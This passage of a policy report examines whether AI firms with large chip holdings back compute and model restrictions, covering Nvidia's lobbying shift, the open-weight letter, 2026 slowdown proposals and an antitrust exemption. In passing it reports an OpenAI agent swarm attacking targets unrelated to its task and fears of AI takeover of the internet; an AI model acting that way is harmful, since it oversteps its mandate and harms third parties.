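| American buyers first | Lobbied against the GAIN AI Act | America should get the most advanced chips first |
| Tracking | Untested and perhaps not feasible | Compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States |
| Smuggling | "Tall tales" | A real problem that needs government help |
| Limits on sales to China | Lobbied to sell more | Congress and the administration should set them |
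| Remote access | Objected only through ITI | Supports putting the new rule into law |

Banks noticed the first of these changes. At the hearing he told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his 2025 bill, and asked, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Huang, who had told reporters a year earlier that the bill would harm the United States, replied that he did not remember saying so and did not know the bill's details. Banks's figure is close to Nvidia's total lobbying spending for 2025, so the company must have spent less than that on his bill.

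The change was also smaller than it may appear from the table. Huang's written testimony did not endorse any of the three bills. Its first principle was that the world should build its AI on American technology, the same argument he had always used to defend sales to China. He had defended those sales again in the House two days earlier. Fleet Intelligence covered a little over 100,000 chips, about as many as SpaceX agreed to rent to Google in one deal. The new requirement did not cover every buyer abroad, whereas the Chip Security Act might. Nvidia also had less to fear from a tracking law once it had a working tool, because the law would bind AMD and other sellers too.

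### Why Nvidia moved

Nvidia's business hardly changed between September and the end of November. It sold the same chips to mostly the same customers, and demand still exceeded supply. The only relevant change was that it stopped its licensed H200 sales in China, which were a very small part of its revenue. A theory based on a firm's holdings or business model would have predicted the same position for Nvidia in both months.

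Political pressure explains the timing best. Nvidia announced the new measures 18 days after its chief executive resigned and the day before the first hearing. Scott told Huang that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the committee, accused Huang of lying about his sales. The bills had broad support before November, but Nvidia had beaten a popular bill in 2025 with the White House's help. It could no longer count on that help once the administration was tightening the rules and discussing whether the commerce secretary should go.

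Nvidia had relatively little revenue at stake, which made it easier to give way. If it had kept selling $2.4 billion of licensed chips a quarter in China, as it did in the quarter to October, it would have made $14.4 billion there over the 18 months of the AI OVERWATCH bar. That is about 2% of the roughly $646 billion it would take in from data centres over the same period at its latest rate. Nvidia had in any case told investors to expect nothing from China. Huang estimated the Chinese market for competitive chips at $50 billion a year. That would come to $75 billion over 18 months, or nearly 12% of the data-centre total, but only if both governments allowed such sales.

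But a low expected loss cannot explain why Nvidia waited until November to give way. H200s shipped to China had brought in even less in the quarter to July, and in September ITI was still asking Congress to remove the bills. If the size of the loss had determined its position, Nvidia should have given way in the summer.

Huang gave a different explanation, testifying that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, NVIDIA's place in geopolitics". A change of mind is believable on smuggling, because he conceded facts that embarrassed the company and its board set up a new committee on national security and export controls. It is less convincing on sales to China, which he was still defending that week. He mostly accepted that Congress would decide on those sales, which it was about to do anyway.

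If the defence bill becomes law in December 2026, the ban on Blackwell-class chips will expire around the middle of 2028. Renewal would then test Nvidia's change of position, provided the scandal has faded and China still wants to buy the chips.

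## Rules on open-weight models and the developers who release them

A company with few chips can avoid most of the cost of a large model by downloading one that someone else has trained. Open weights therefore reduce the advantage of owning many chips, so a compute-rich firm that wanted to hurt its rivals should favour restricting open releases. Such restrictions don't ration chips, so firms' positions on them can only help test whether compute-rich firms want to hurt their rivals.

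Running a model takes far less hardware than training it. In October 2026 Meta released an open-weight model with 816 billion parameters (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 816 gigabytes and fit in the combined memory of two Apple desktop computers.

But many compute-rich firms also rent out their chips, which gives them a reason to like free models. In a hypothetical example, a closed developer charges a customer $100 for work that needs $40 of computing rented from a cloud company. If the customer switches to a free model that needs the same computing, the closed developer loses its $60 margin, but the cloud company still earns $40, and more if the customer spends some of the savings on extra work. The cloud company loses only if the customer moves the work to its own machines, or if the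 cloud company owns a large part of the closed developer.

### Kimi K3 and the proposed restrictions

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. Some US officials then reportedly considered banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

Officials had tried to restrict Chinese AI before, but colleagues who worried about stifling innovation had stopped every attempt. According to PPC Land's summary of an Axios report, the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese AI labs to its Entity List, which would have effectively barred them from getting US technology without a licence. The White House had considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches.

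An unnamed source in the same account said that leading labs, or people close to them, had asked officials several times a year to ban open-source models. This is the most direct evidence that anyone in the industry privately wanted such a ban, but the source did not name a lab, so the lobbying cannot be attributed to any particular firm.

### The open letter of July 24

Nvidia and Microsoft led the industry's response, an open letter to policymakers. The first version, in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories, including Meta, IBM, Mistral, Hugging Face, Mozilla, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. By August 3 more than 270 organisations had signed, according to the updated copy in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

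The signatories argued that open weights let startups and universities build on advanced models without training their own, increase competition, and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They admitted that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they thought that defenders needed models as capable as the attackers' and that outside researchers could find flaws in open models. They asked the government to expand access to computing for startups and researchers, pay for shared training data and tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas".

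The letter does not mention China, export controls or training thresholds, so a company could sign it and still support a limit on chip sales, or even a restriction on Chinese models that it did not consider premature. The signatories also did not explain how startups would get more computing power, so the large chip owners among them made no commitment to provide it.

The table compares the largest firms' responses with Epoch AI's estimates of their chip holdings.

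| Firm | Chips owned, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Main interests affected by open weights | Letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 million | Sells closed models and cloud computing | Signed after first abstaining |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | Sells cloud computing, owns part of OpenAI | In the first version |
| Amazon | about 2.5 million | Sells cloud computing, owns part of Anthropic | Signed later |
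| Meta | 2.3 million | Sells advertising, releases some open models | In the first version |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | Rents out computing | Did not sign |
| SpaceX | 0.55 million | Sells closed models, rents out chips | Signed later |
| OpenAI | almost none | Sells closed models | Signed after first abstaining |
| Anthropic | almost none | Sells closed models | Did not sign |
| Nvidia | no large fleet known | Sells chips | In the first version |

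The four largest owners, which together held about two-thirds of the world's AI compute, all signed. By signing, they passed up a good opportunity to use regulation to keep out firms with fewer chips.

### Who profits from open weights

Nvidia has a commercial interest in open weights because everyone who runs a model needs chips. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, added that companies running open models could become Nvidia's main customers in the longer term, because OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend less on Nvidia, partly by building their own chips.

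Microsoft's interests are more mixed. It can rent out computing for any model, but it also owns a large part of OpenAI, and open models can threaten its software business. Patience (2026) pointed out in *Meta Reopens Its Models* that PC makers could build features on a free Meta model without paying for Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Microsoft still helped lead the campaign, which suggests it expected to gain more from its cloud business than it might lose elsewhere.

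Anthropic earns most of its money from paid access to closed models, so a free model of similar quality threatens its prices. David Sacks, by then an outside adviser to the White House, wrote that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". In September, the Chinese state media outlet People's Daily made a similar charge in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), attacking an essay in which Dario Amodei had called for restrictions on China's AI development.

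Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the three main sellers of closed models, did not sign the letter's first version, which partly supports Sacks's explanation. Their products explain their absence better than their chip holdings do, because Google owned more AI chips than anyone else and OpenAI owned almost none.

But Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had already told reporters on July 23 that "having more models is a good thing". Forlini suggested that OpenAI worried about officials deciding which models companies could offer. OpenAI had needed to work closely with the government before releasing a model in June. That month, the administration also effectively forced two of Anthropic's models off the market, so Anthropic would have had at least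 as much reason to sign.

### Amodei's reply

Amodei replied on Anthropic's website on July 27 that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He agreed with the signatories that open models widen access, give customers more control and, for some uses, strengthen competition. He argued that a ban on American businesses using Chinese models would not stop criminals or foreign armies. He acknowledged that it would protect American AI companies from competition, but wrote that this "has never been my goal".

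He also said the United States should keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, act against industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt from the tests.

Amodei mainly disagreed with the signatories over whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He thought it at least as likely to help attackers more, especially in biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly while a defence would take years. Mark Zuckerberg was less worried in Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone* two weeks later. He argued that people had been able to make harmful compounds for decades but had rarely caused a significant problem, perhaps because there was little money in it. He also pointed out that Hugging Face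 had used open models to repair vulnerabilities after a recent security incident.

Zuckerberg's example shows that open models can help defenders against cyberattacks, where a repair may take hours or days, but it provides little evidence about biology. The historical record is reassuring only if something other than the difficulty of the work stopped people, because a capable model could remove that difficulty. Amodei reasonably wanted to settle the question with tests, but someone would still have to decide how much risk a model could pose before the government blocked its release.

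A test with the same pass mark for every model would be harder on open-weight developers because they cannot monitor users or withdraw access, which is also why SB 1047 would have been harder on them. Amodei mentioned new training methods that might make open models safer, but if those methods did not work, his third measure could stop the release of the most capable open models without a formal ban.

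The proposal on distillation also fits Anthropic's commercial interests better than the statement about bans does. Amodei wrote that distillation needs much less computing than training from scratch and lets Chinese developers build better models than their chips would normally allow. It also lets them copy abilities that Anthropic paid to develop. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied the government for help against it, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). The letter's signatories defended distillation as a common technique but also accepted targeted legal measures against unlawful copying.

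Anthropic publicly rejected the rule that would have protected it most directly from free Chinese models, but it supported chip controls and distillation rules that would slow the companies making those models. Its absence from the letter is not evidence that it wanted a ban.

### Meta's release policy

Meta was the best-known American developer of open-weight models until April 2026, when it released Muse Spark as a closed model, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026). Its best model was still closed when it signed the letter in July. On August 5 it released Muse Spark 1.2, an improved version, again without the weights.

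Five days later Meta partly reversed course. It published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a smaller model with 30 billion parameters, under a licence that places almost no limits on commercial use. It also promised an open version of Muse Spark 1.2, which came out on October 15 under a licence that lets many developers use it for free but limits commercial use. Meta has also given its independent directors the power to approve safety criteria for releases.

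Meta's current policy is to release some models openly, including a version of its flagship, but it has not promised to release every model. Zuckerberg wrote only that Meta would resume releasing "some" open models, according to Patience. Patience also explained that openness costs Meta less than it would cost OpenAI or Anthropic, because Meta earns its money mainly from advertising and was unlikely to sell much access to a model of Muse Glimmer's size. But giving models away earns nothing directly, and Meta had raised its planned capital spending for 2026 to at least $130 billion, so it may find it harder to justify publishing a model that customers would pay for.

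Zuckerberg did, however, support export controls on chips. In the August essay, he wrote, "Export controls on silicon have been successful for slowing the progress of foreign labs," and called continuing them the right strategy, as quoted in The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision* (2026). He also opposed restricting Americans' access to foreign open models, according to Patience.

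This is some evidence for the claim, since one of the largest chip owners supported a compute restriction that held back its competitors. But Meta also had a reason unrelated to the chips it owned. Patience reported that DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers had taken a large share of open-model downloads while Meta's Llama models stalled, and export controls slow those developers down. Zuckerberg also asked for less than Anthropic, which wanted no powerful chips sold to China. The controls in August already allowed H200 sales under licence, so he could support continuing the controls without opposing those sales.

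### Smaller developers and startups

Mistral and Hugging Face were among the letter's first 25 signatories, and EleutherAI signed later. Hugging Face and EleutherAI, along with Mozilla, had supported California's plan for a public computing cluster in 2024, so requesting more computing power was not new for them. The two have objected to compute-based rules mainly because of the duties those rules place on developers. Their views and Mistral's on chip sales to China are not established.

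Mistral might profit from an American ban on Chinese open models, since customers would need a replacement. Its signature is therefore slightly stronger evidence that it opposes release limits in general than if Mistral depended on Chinese models. But the letter does not mention China, so it does not show how Mistral would view a ban on Chinese models alone.

Ai2, an American non-profit that develops open models, did not sign. Its position on release limits and chip controls is not established either.

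Startups that build products on other companies' models had more at stake. Harry Godfrey, who runs the Little Tech Association, a group representing nearly 200 startups, said a ban "would be an existential threat to hundreds of companies" (quoted in *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models*, 2026). Michele Catasta, the president of Replit, which sells AI tools for building software, told Forlini that a ban would set an awful precedent and that Chinese models could put useful pressure on prices.

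Limits on chip exports may make computing cheaper for these startups in the United States, but they may also delay the next free Chinese model. Which effect matters more depends on how much a startup spends on renting chips and how much it would have to pay for a closed model if it had no free one to use.

### DeepSeek and Moonshot on chip limits

DeepSeek's founder called the embargo on advanced chips the company's main constraint, and Anthropic later quoted the remark in defence of the controls. According to TBPN Digest (2026), Amodei made the same argument at Davos in January 2026, saying that Chinese AI leaders blamed the embargo for holding them back.

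In July 2026, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions for Kimi K3 because demand had outgrown its computing power, as Shen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*. Later that month it was seeking more Nvidia Blackwell chips for its next model, Kimi K4, which it planned to make significantly larger, according to Chen (2026) in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*. By early November it was reportedly trying to rent Nvidia chips from European neoclouds, a route that American law did not yet restrict, according to Hess (2026) in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*. The new rule on remote access took effect two weeks later.

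The public remark by DeepSeek's founder is fairly credible because it gave Washington a reason to keep the controls. Moonshot's pause in subscriptions is weaker evidence about export limits, since a surge in demand can leave any company short of computing power. The pause also concerns the chips that run a finished model, whereas Moonshot reportedly wanted the Blackwell chips for its next model.

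Neither company signed the July letter, and their views on American limits on releasing or using open models are not established. Both publish weights, which is especially useful to a developer short of chips. Customers whom Moonshot cannot serve can run Kimi K3 on their own hardware or through an American cloud company. A ban on American use would prevent this in the United States, while the chip limits would still restrict how many customers Moonshot could serve itself.

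## Proposals to pause training or cap everyone's compute

Most restrictions in the earlier disputes applied only to certain buyers, exporters or developers, whereas a pause in training or a cap on the supply of AI chips would bind every developer. The largest users of compute would give up the most growth, but their smaller rivals might never catch up. Whether a compute-rich firm should favour such a limit therefore depends on exactly what the limit stops.

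### What each kind of limit would freeze

Suppose a leader owns 5 million chips and plans to reach 10 million, while a challenger owns 1 million and plans to reach 4 million (these numbers are invented). If governments stopped the production of new chips, the leader would forgo 5 million chips and the challenger 3 million. The leader would forgo more, but it would still have five times as many chips as the challenger, compared with two and a half times as many if both carried out their plans.

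A complete stop would also save a company that owns compute and planned to buy more from paying higher prices, while the compute it already owns would still gain value. OpenAI and Anthropic rent compute, so their rents would rise.

A halt to training, by contrast, would limit how companies use the chips they already own. They could still run finished models but could not train larger ones, and cloud companies would lose the rent that labs pay for training. The developer with the best finished model would keep its lead, whether or not it owned its chips.

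| Limit | What firms could still do | Who would probably gain on rivals |
|---|---|---|
| No new chips | Train and run models on existing fleets | The largest chip owners |
| No new data centres | Put newer chips into existing sites | Owners of sites with ample power |
| No large training runs | Run finished models | The developer with the best model |
| A wait before a new model may help build the next one | Continue research with older models | Developers behind the leader |

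The claim that compute-rich firms favour restrictions makes a clear prediction only about limits on chips and data centres.

### The 2023 pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories wanted all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused.

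Elon Musk signed the pause letter about two weeks after registering xAI as a company in Nevada, which he announced publicly in July. Signing could have been an attempt to catch up, because the pause would have held OpenAI at GPT-4 while a newcomer could train anything up to that level. xAI had little compute at the time, so if the signature did serve a commercial interest, it was the reverse of what the claim predicts.

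Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that a pause "made little sense back then" because the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He argued that safety researchers would therefore have learned little from the extra time, and compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

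### The slowdown proposals of September 2026

Amodei published that essay on September 12, 2026, because he now believed that AI companies had to slow down. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, he wrote, mainly because models were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

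He proposed three steps, which he called pacing:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not others did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", with government help where the law makes this difficult.
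3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". For the third step, he described several possible agreements, which *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists in order of difficulty. The easiest would ban obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Joint testing of models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. Amodei rated a full pause as the hardest.

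Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that three rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours. Musk wrote "Dario is right", Sam Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier", and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but thought the details needed work. Berkowitz also wrote that Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, which is hard to reconcile with his 2023 signature.

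The leaders attached different conditions. Amodei did not want democracies to slow down by more than their lead over China, because Chinese projects would then pull ahead. By this reasoning, limits on chip sales to China make a slowdown safer by lengthening the lead. Altman said progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", and that OpenAI did not need to wait for a law to act on safety.

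### Was Anthropic protecting its lead?

The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of making a case to "concentrate enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic", as quoted in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, made a more careful version of this criticism. He pointed out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and about to sell shares to the public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Karpf granted that the concern might be genuine.

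The timing fits the criticism and Amodei's own explanation equally well. He saw no use for a pause in 2023, when Anthropic was behind OpenAI, and wanted a slowdown once it was ahead. But the incident and the faster progress he cited also date from 2026.

The endorsements are harder to explain as self-interest. If a slowdown keeps firms in their current order, those behind the leader should oppose it, yet Musk and Altman agreed with Amodei. Musk had a separate commercial reason to be friendly to Anthropic, which was renting computing power from SpaceX. But a slowdown that reduced Anthropic's need for chips would have put some of that income at risk.

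Executives could also endorse a slowdown without much risk that Washington would soon impose one. President Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy" two days after the essay appeared, and Republican leaders in Congress were in no hurry to act, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Berkowitz suggested instead that restraint might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. Altman did make one visible sacrifice by postponing OpenAI's share sale beyond 2026, saying the company had too much safety work to do.

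### Meta, Nvidia and Cohere

Mark Zuckerberg refused to join calls for an industry-wide slowdown. He thought each company was responsible for making its own technology safe, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). A worried company could pause by itself, he thought, according to Reuters' *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026). He expected customers and competition to enforce safety. Jensen Huang took a similar position, saying AI companies should "run as fast as they can", as quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (2026).

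Huang's interest is clear, since Nvidia would sell fewer chips if its customers slowed down. Zuckerberg's is less clear. Meta had one of the largest stocks of chips, but its models trailed its competitors'. A cap on new chips would have protected its hardware advantage over most rivals, while a halt to training would have kept its models behind. The actual proposal was closer to a halt to training.

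Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI lab Cohere, objected that "a handful of the most powerful labs" in one country would decide how fast the technology advances. Cohere might gain if the leading labs slowed down and it did not, so his opposition suggests he fears that the leading labs' standards would bind smaller labs too.

### Remarks and company positions

Formal policy requests are better evidence of what a company will lobby for than its chief executive's posts on X, which commit it to very little. Only Anthropic and OpenAI are known to have made formal requests on this subject.

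On the day of the essay, Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, repeated the company's calls for limits on chip sales to China and mandatory tests of leading models. She also wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe models. None of these proposals was a general limit on compute.

OpenAI had promised in its policy statement a few days earlier to support international approaches to "determining when and how development should slow or stop", according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). This went further than Altman's remarks because it allowed for a stop, but it did not specify the conditions.

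| Firm | Chips owned, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Leader's remark | Company's policy request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 million | Hassabis for the direction of Amodei's plan | Not established |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | Not established | Not established |
| Amazon | about 2.5 million | Not established | Not established |
| Meta | 2.3 million | Zuckerberg against coordination | Not established |
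| Oracle | just over 1 million | Not established | Not established |
| SpaceXAI | 0.55 million | Musk for | Not established |
| OpenAI | almost none | Altman for slowing, not stopping | International rules on when to slow or stop |
| Anthropic | almost none | Amodei for slowing, against a pause | Tests by law, later a wait before AI improves AI |
| Nvidia | no large fleet known | Huang against | Not established |

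On September 29, six AI firms signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia at the meeting, so it included people who had just disagreed in public about slowing down but could all accept audits.

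### Anthropic's speed limit

On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believed that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that companies could build it safely. He wanted a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing.

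Anthropic also imposed limits on itself. It would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and it delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The law Amodei proposed would require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh.

The gap between 14 days and 60 has an easy commercial explanation, since a law would bind Anthropic's rivals and a voluntary wait does not. But a mandatory wait is an odd choice for a company that wants to lock in its lead, because the leader has the strongest model to use for research and would probably lose the most by leaving it idle. Investors did not seem worried about the cost. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, although they had fallen below their initial price the week before.

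Other parts of Amodei's essay also seem inconsistent with an attempt to get rules that favor his company. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which he wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, and did not want compliance to protect AI companies from lawsuits. A company trying to use regulation to protect itself would have good reason to ask for the opposite on both points.

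### The antitrust exemption

Competitors who agree to hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law, even if they mean well. Suspicion is reasonable because a joint delay can save them a great deal of money. If four developers each plan to spend $10 billion on a new model mainly because the others are doing so, agreeing to wait lets them put off $40 billion of spending while their customers go without a better product. Developers can have this motive whether or not they own chips. A lab that rents chips by the month might even save more than one that has already bought them.

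On July 13, two months before Amodei's first essay, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks submitted an amendment to the defence bill that would have allowed such agreements. The text, amendment 6561, follows an unrelated tribute in the Congressional Record's *Senate Resolution 801* (2026). It would have created two exemptions:

- Companies could share information or help each other in order to deal with AI security risks.
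- They could coordinate on "delaying or otherwise limiting" the development, training, testing, use or release of AI, if they first told the attorney general which risk they were addressing and how far the limit would go.

The risks included help with biological or cyber weapons, damage to critical infrastructure, loss of human control, theft by a hostile country, and AI that improves itself in a way that makes such harms reasonably likely. A company sued over an agreement would have had to prove that it acted in good faith and that its only purpose, except for an "insubstantial part", was to reduce these risks.

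These conditions would have made it risky to disguise an ordinary cartel as a safety measure, but the safeguards had gaps. Companies had to notify the attorney general but did not need approval, and the amendment exempted their notices from disclosure. It expressly ruled out price-fixing and dividing up markets only under the information-sharing exemption, so companies coordinating a delay would have had to rely on the exclusive-purpose test to determine what was allowed.

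The amendment would probably have protected an agreement to train smaller models or to train them later. Its list of permitted limits did not mention making or buying chips, so it would have been much less likely to protect an agreement to freeze everyone's chip fleet.

Earlier in 2026, senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the defence bill, apparently from antitrust law, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. It has not been established whether any firm lobbied for it. Amodei wanted the government to grant waivers for coordination, which Gomez opposed. Altman did not think OpenAI had to wait for a waiver. Zuckerberg had cited liability and competition as reasons to stay out, and by September 20 plaintiffs were using the same argument in an antitrust suit against four of Meta's rivals, according to Constantin (2026),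 in *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence*.

### The superintelligence ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would pause advanced AI development and outlaw both AI that far exceeds human abilities and systems that show listed "precursor" traits. Even companies with large fleets of chips could not use them to develop the most advanced models.

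The firms' formal positions on the bill are not established. In his November essay, Amodei ruled out supporting a pause under present conditions, though he added that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Altman's view that pacing does not mean stopping also conflicts with the bill. Both men were discussing pauses in general, and their remarks do not amount to lobbying against the bill.

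### Data centres and chip production

A limit on new data centres would protect existing owners more directly. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Huamani and Chan that governments could slow AI by restricting the electricity, water and other resources that data centres use. Rivals would then be unable to get the power connections that some companies already had.

The largest owners of compute have instead tried to make data centre construction more acceptable to the public. In March 2026 all five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), along with OpenAI and xAI, pledged that their new data centres would not raise household electricity prices, according to the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026). The pledge does not respond to any particular limit on construction, and the firms'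 positions on such limits are not established. But companies that hoped public opposition would stop their rivals from expanding would have had little reason to calm it.

No AI firm is known to have taken a position on capping chip production itself. Nvidia would have an obvious reason to oppose a cap. The positions of Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta would depend on whether they valued their present lead more than their planned growth. The claim that compute-rich firms favour restrictions is therefore untested on the policy that would most benefit firms that already own chips.

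## Comparing holdings with positions across the cases

Nine firms could each have taken a position in seven disputes, for a total of 63 possible positions, and 35 are on the public record. The table shows each as support for the restriction (S), opposition (O) or mixed (M). A dash means the firm has no known position.

The number grades the evidence, with 1 for the firm's own public statement and 2 for an outside report. An L marks a leader's personal remark. Trade-association letters do not count here. The rankings use Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025.

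| Firm | Rank by chips owned | Rank by chips used | SB 1047 | Diffusion Rule | Chip sales to China | GAIN AI Act | 2026 chip bills | Limits on open weights | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1 | 2 | O1 | O1 | – | – | – | O1 | S1L |
| Microsoft | 2 | – | O1 | M1 | – | S1 | – | O1 | – |
| Amazon | 3 | – | O2 | – | – | S2 | – | O1 | – |
| Meta | 4 | 4 | O1 | – | – | – | – | O1 | O1L |
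| Oracle | 5 | – | – | O1 | – | – | – | – | – |
| SpaceXAI | 7 | 5 | S1L | – | – | – | – | O1 | S1L |
| OpenAI | almost none | 1 | O1 | M1 | – | – | – | O1 | S1 |
| Anthropic | almost none | 3 | M1 | S1 | S1 | S2 | S1 | M1 | S1 |
| Nvidia | sells chips | – | – | O1 | O1 | O1 | M1 | O1 | O1L |

Some of these scores are judgement calls. Anthropic counts as mixed on SB 1047 because it thought the final bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs but never asked the governor to sign it. OpenAI proposed keeping the Diffusion Rule's country tiers but dropping the caps, and American Action Forum's *The Forthcoming Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* also judged this proposal similar to the existing system. Anthropic rejected a ban on open weights but wanted tests that could block some releases. Meta gets a dash on sales to China because Mark Zuckerberg praised the export controls when they already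 allowed licensed H200 sales.

The five hyperscalers opposed the restriction in 11 of their 15 known positions and supported it in three. Two of the supporting positions are Microsoft's and Amazon's backing for priority access to chips, and the third is a remark by Demis Hassabis. OpenAI and Anthropic, which owned almost no chips, supported the restriction in six of their 11 positions, but five of those six are Anthropic's. Ranking firms by the chips they use doesn't show a clearer pattern, since OpenAI, the heaviest user, was much less supportive than Anthropic, which used fewer.

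### Other codings of the same firms

The Future of Life Institute's *Lobbying on AI safety regulations* (2025) records where five of these firms stood on state AI laws. It agrees with the table on SB 1047, except that it lists Anthropic's position as "cautious support" where the table lists it as mixed. The institute organised the 2023 pause letter and campaigns for AI regulation, so it might judge opponents harshly, but it cites the firms' letters for most of these entries.

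The sheet also covers a dispute outside the seven cases, over whether federal law should override state AI laws. In 2025 Google, Meta and OpenAI supported an override, Anthropic lobbied against it, and the institute found no public position for xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic both rented their chips but again disagreed, and OpenAI sided with two of the largest chip owners.

In a larger study, *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) used a language model to sort all 10,068 comments that the White House collected in early 2025 for its AI Action Plan by type of organisation and outlook. They also read 45 of the comments closely, including those of 16 large technology companies. They concluded that companies' positions "vary by business model, size, and perceived strategic advantage". They classed OpenAI, Meta and Amazon as "accelerationists", who want fast development and few rules.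 Microsoft and IBM emphasised trust and voluntary standards, and Anthropic was almost the only large company to put safety first.

These groups do not follow chip ownership, because Meta and Amazon owned many chips and OpenAI owned almost none. But the labels are too broad to settle whether holdings predict positions. The instructions to the model listed "export controls" among the phrases typical of a "National Security Hawk", so a company that wanted stricter controls and one that wanted looser ones could receive the same label. In the researchers' comparison, two models also disagreed on about 15% of the outlooks. Nvidia was not among the 16 companies. *Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) applied topic modelling to letters from the same consultation, but this method finds the subjects that people raise, not the side they take.

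The study also reports that Anthropic's comment asked for "appropriate export restrictions on certain model weights". Carvão and colleagues read this as a disagreement with Meta over openness, because Meta opposed export controls on open weights. But the phrase could refer only to closed weights, which the Diffusion Rule already controlled, so it does not contradict Dario Amodei's later statement that Anthropic never advocated a ban.

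Evidence from other industries is older and less direct. Stigler's study of truck-weight limits found that economic interests helped predict the laws states passed, but a company's public position can differ from the laws it gets.

### A test with seven firms

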